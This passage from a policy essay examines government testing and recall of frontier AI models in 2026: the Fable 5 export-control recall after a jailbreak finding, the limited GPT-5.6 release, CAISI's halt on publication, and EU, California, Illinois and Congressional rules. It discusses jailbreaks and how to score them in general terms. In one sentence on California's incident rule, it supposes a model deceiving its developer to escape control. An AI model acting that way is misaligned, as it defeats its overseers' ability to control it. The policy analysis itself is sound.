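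The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. It also reported that Anthropic had complained of receiving no detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

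Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the recall did little to reduce the danger, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The institutes had relied on similar comparisons in 2024. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government never published a response.

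The company then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

It is encouraging that government specialists at CAISI examined the safeguards before the controls ended. But if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, as CAISI judged, it is unclear why the government recalled the model. Officials may have thought that even a small gap was unacceptable, or they may have acted before anyone had properly assessed the finding. The public can't tell, because it has CAISI's opinion only in Anthropic's words.

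Earlier, on 26 June, the government had allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). His statement shows that he made the decision, but not what standard he applied.

Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each one on four points:

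- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools offer;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. A shared scale would help companies and officials respond consistently. An institute would be a better choice to do the scoring than a developer, which would be tempted to rate jailbreaks of its own products as minor.

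### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Reuters reported on 26 June that OpenAI described the limit as temporary.

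CAISI then ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that the model would go on general release two days later. A source told Mitchell that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release it. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide on releases.

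The official was right about the law, since the executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory clearance. But OpenAI had limited its launch at the government's request and widened it after government tests, and said at the time that it would have preferred a different kind of release. OpenAI could probably have refused the request, but the government had forced a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier.

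Government testing probably helped to end the restrictions on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. There is less reason to think that an institute's findings caused either restriction, because Amazon's report prompted the one on Fable 5, and the White House made its request to OpenAI while still working out how to test such models. The public record shows that government tests reassured officials who were already worried, but it contains no case of an institute discovering a danger and getting a release postponed.

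### The American center stops publishing

By the time CAISI tested the two models, the administration had reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on the abilities of leading AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported this in June, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The Associated Press later reported the halt as fact.

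The halt was not quite complete, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July is public and the center still publishes guidance on testing methods. But the government no longer publishes what it finds in American models, and those findings are more valuable to Americans, who mostly use American models.

The center's management has also changed. According to a report by The Information that Reuters summarised, in about April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help him run it: Michael Kratsios of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that the center's staff had more recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

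Cairncross's office is now involved in nearly every stage of the process. It presented the unpublished testing framework to companies, helped ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The Information reported that the office also wrote the letter refusing to release key documents about the framework. This involvement may help the government act faster on an urgent finding, but it also lets an office that influences releases help decide whether anyone sees the evidence for its own decisions.

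### What evaluators should publish

The arguments for secrecy are strongest for particular kinds of detail. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian innovation ministry written for the international network of government institutes, recommends transparency by default and identifies three things to withhold:

- test questions that contain dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon;
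- methods of attack that a criminal could copy;
- test questions that developers could use to train their next model.

An evaluator can still publish its conclusions in all of these cases. For a dangerous set of questions, it can publish how it wrote and checked the questions, along with harmless invented examples. For a jailbreak, it can describe the set-up in general terms and send the full method to the developer and other government institutes.

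ISED also distinguishes three audiences. Developers may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive results under suitable controls. The public should learn enough to understand a result and judge its quality. Withholding information from the public therefore leaves open whether to share it with a parliamentary committee or a foreign institute.

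At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of a test, its method, the exact version and settings of the model, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may not be better.

STREAM, a standard published in 2025, applies similar principles to chemical and biological risks. It lists what developers should report about their tests, such as the threat each test relates to, how testers scored the answers, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities and how human experts performed. The standard weakens the case for publishing nothing about the most sensitive subjects, because readers can learn that a test was well designed without learning how to make a pathogen.

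Even a conclusion published without details can help an attacker. If an institute announced that one model was unusually good at planning cyberattacks, criminals would know which model to try first. Delaying publication is often better than permanent secrecy. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in a day and described them about two months later, when the description was of little use to attackers. Delay works less well when nobody can fix the problem, as with a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are public. But in that case defenders need a warning too, and attackers can run the same tests themselves.

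CAISI could follow most of this advice without endangering anyone. It could publish the number of models it had tested before release, the subjects the tests covered, the number of serious faults it found and whether the developer had fixed them. ISED recommends a template for evaluation reports that CAISI produced. Security might justify keeping some results classified, but it doesn't explain a halt on publishing results for American models generally, including reassuring ones such as CAISI's reported praise for Fable 5's safeguards.

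### Duties in Europe, California and Illinois

The institutes' agreements with developers let the parties decide whether to publish the findings and how to act on them. European and state rules create some duties that a developer can't negotiate away.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for severe risks. A developer can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed under the code, or if it searched early enough, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified.

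The first exception spares minor updates, but it depends on a comparison that the developer makes itself. The second is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though it gives a developer little reason to help train more of them. A developer that uses either exception must justify this to the EU's AI Office. It must also send the office any reports from outside evaluators that it can share, so a finding can reach a regulator without the developer's managers first judging its importance. The public may see only a summary with sensitive material removed.

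Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on the European market. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and impose fines. These powers let the Commission act against a model that breaks the rules, but the Act does not require every model to be approved before release.

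California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by saying that it used none. It may remove trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which testing before release can miss.

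Developers in California must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A bad test result usually doesn't count as an incident. For example, a model that deceives its developer to escape control counts, but not if the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. If UK AISI found such behaviour in a test like this a week before a release, the incident rule alone wouldn't require the developer to tell California. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company could break the law if its published assessment denied the behaviour.

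Illinois' SB 315 goes further on scrutiny by providing for annual independent audits. Annual audits are suited to checking a company's general practices, such as whether it follows its own safety policy and passes on bad news. They are too infrequent to examine each model before it comes out, because leading developers now release several a year.

| Rule | Outside scrutiny | Who receives the findings | Power over a release |
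|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Expected for the most capable models, with two exceptions | AI Office; the public may get a summary | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California, SB 53 | Not required, but developers must disclose how much they used | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audit | Depends on the audit rules | An audit alone cannot stop a release |
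| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary government testing | Federal agencies | None under the order |

### Who should be able to block a release

Members of the US Congress have proposed giving the federal government the power that the executive order withholds. Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December 2026, when none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

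Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act differ in what happens if officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay releases. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator that can only block models must notice the danger and act in time. Without fixed standards, it must also explain why a model is too dangerous when earlier ones weren't.

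The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might learn of a problem months before a planned release, which would solve much of the timing problem. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, or in about July 2028 if that happened in January 2027.

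People who favour voluntary testing have a serious case. Governments have tested dozens of models without waiting for legislation, and can change their methods quickly as the technology changes. Engineers who want to help may tell testers about weaknesses that officials would not have thought to ask about. A licensing system could also delay useful products if the regulator had too few specialists to review them promptly.

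Anthropic's response to the recall seems to support this case. The company promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work with its testers, significant computing power, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. These promises go beyond anything in the executive order. But Anthropic announced them on the day the government lifted its export controls, so they are weak evidence of what a company would offer if the government had no power over it.

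Voluntary testing is least reliable when a developer should delay a profitable model because it endangers people who aren't customers. In that case, someone other than the developer needs the authority to stop the release. The events of June 2026 suggest that the American government will claim this authority in an emergency even if Congress hasn't written rules for using it.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. A company facing a recall has an interest in arguing this, but the point about process holds whichever side was right about Fable 5.

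All three bills would put the new regulator in the department that issued the June order and houses the American testing center. A law that only moved the power to block models into a new office there would leave the same officials free to act without explaining themselves. To prevent that, a law would need to require them to state in writing which finding justified a block, let the developer respond, and give a court access to any classified evidence. It could also require the regulator to publish each decision once it was safe to do so, including decisions to let a model go ahead despite poor test results.
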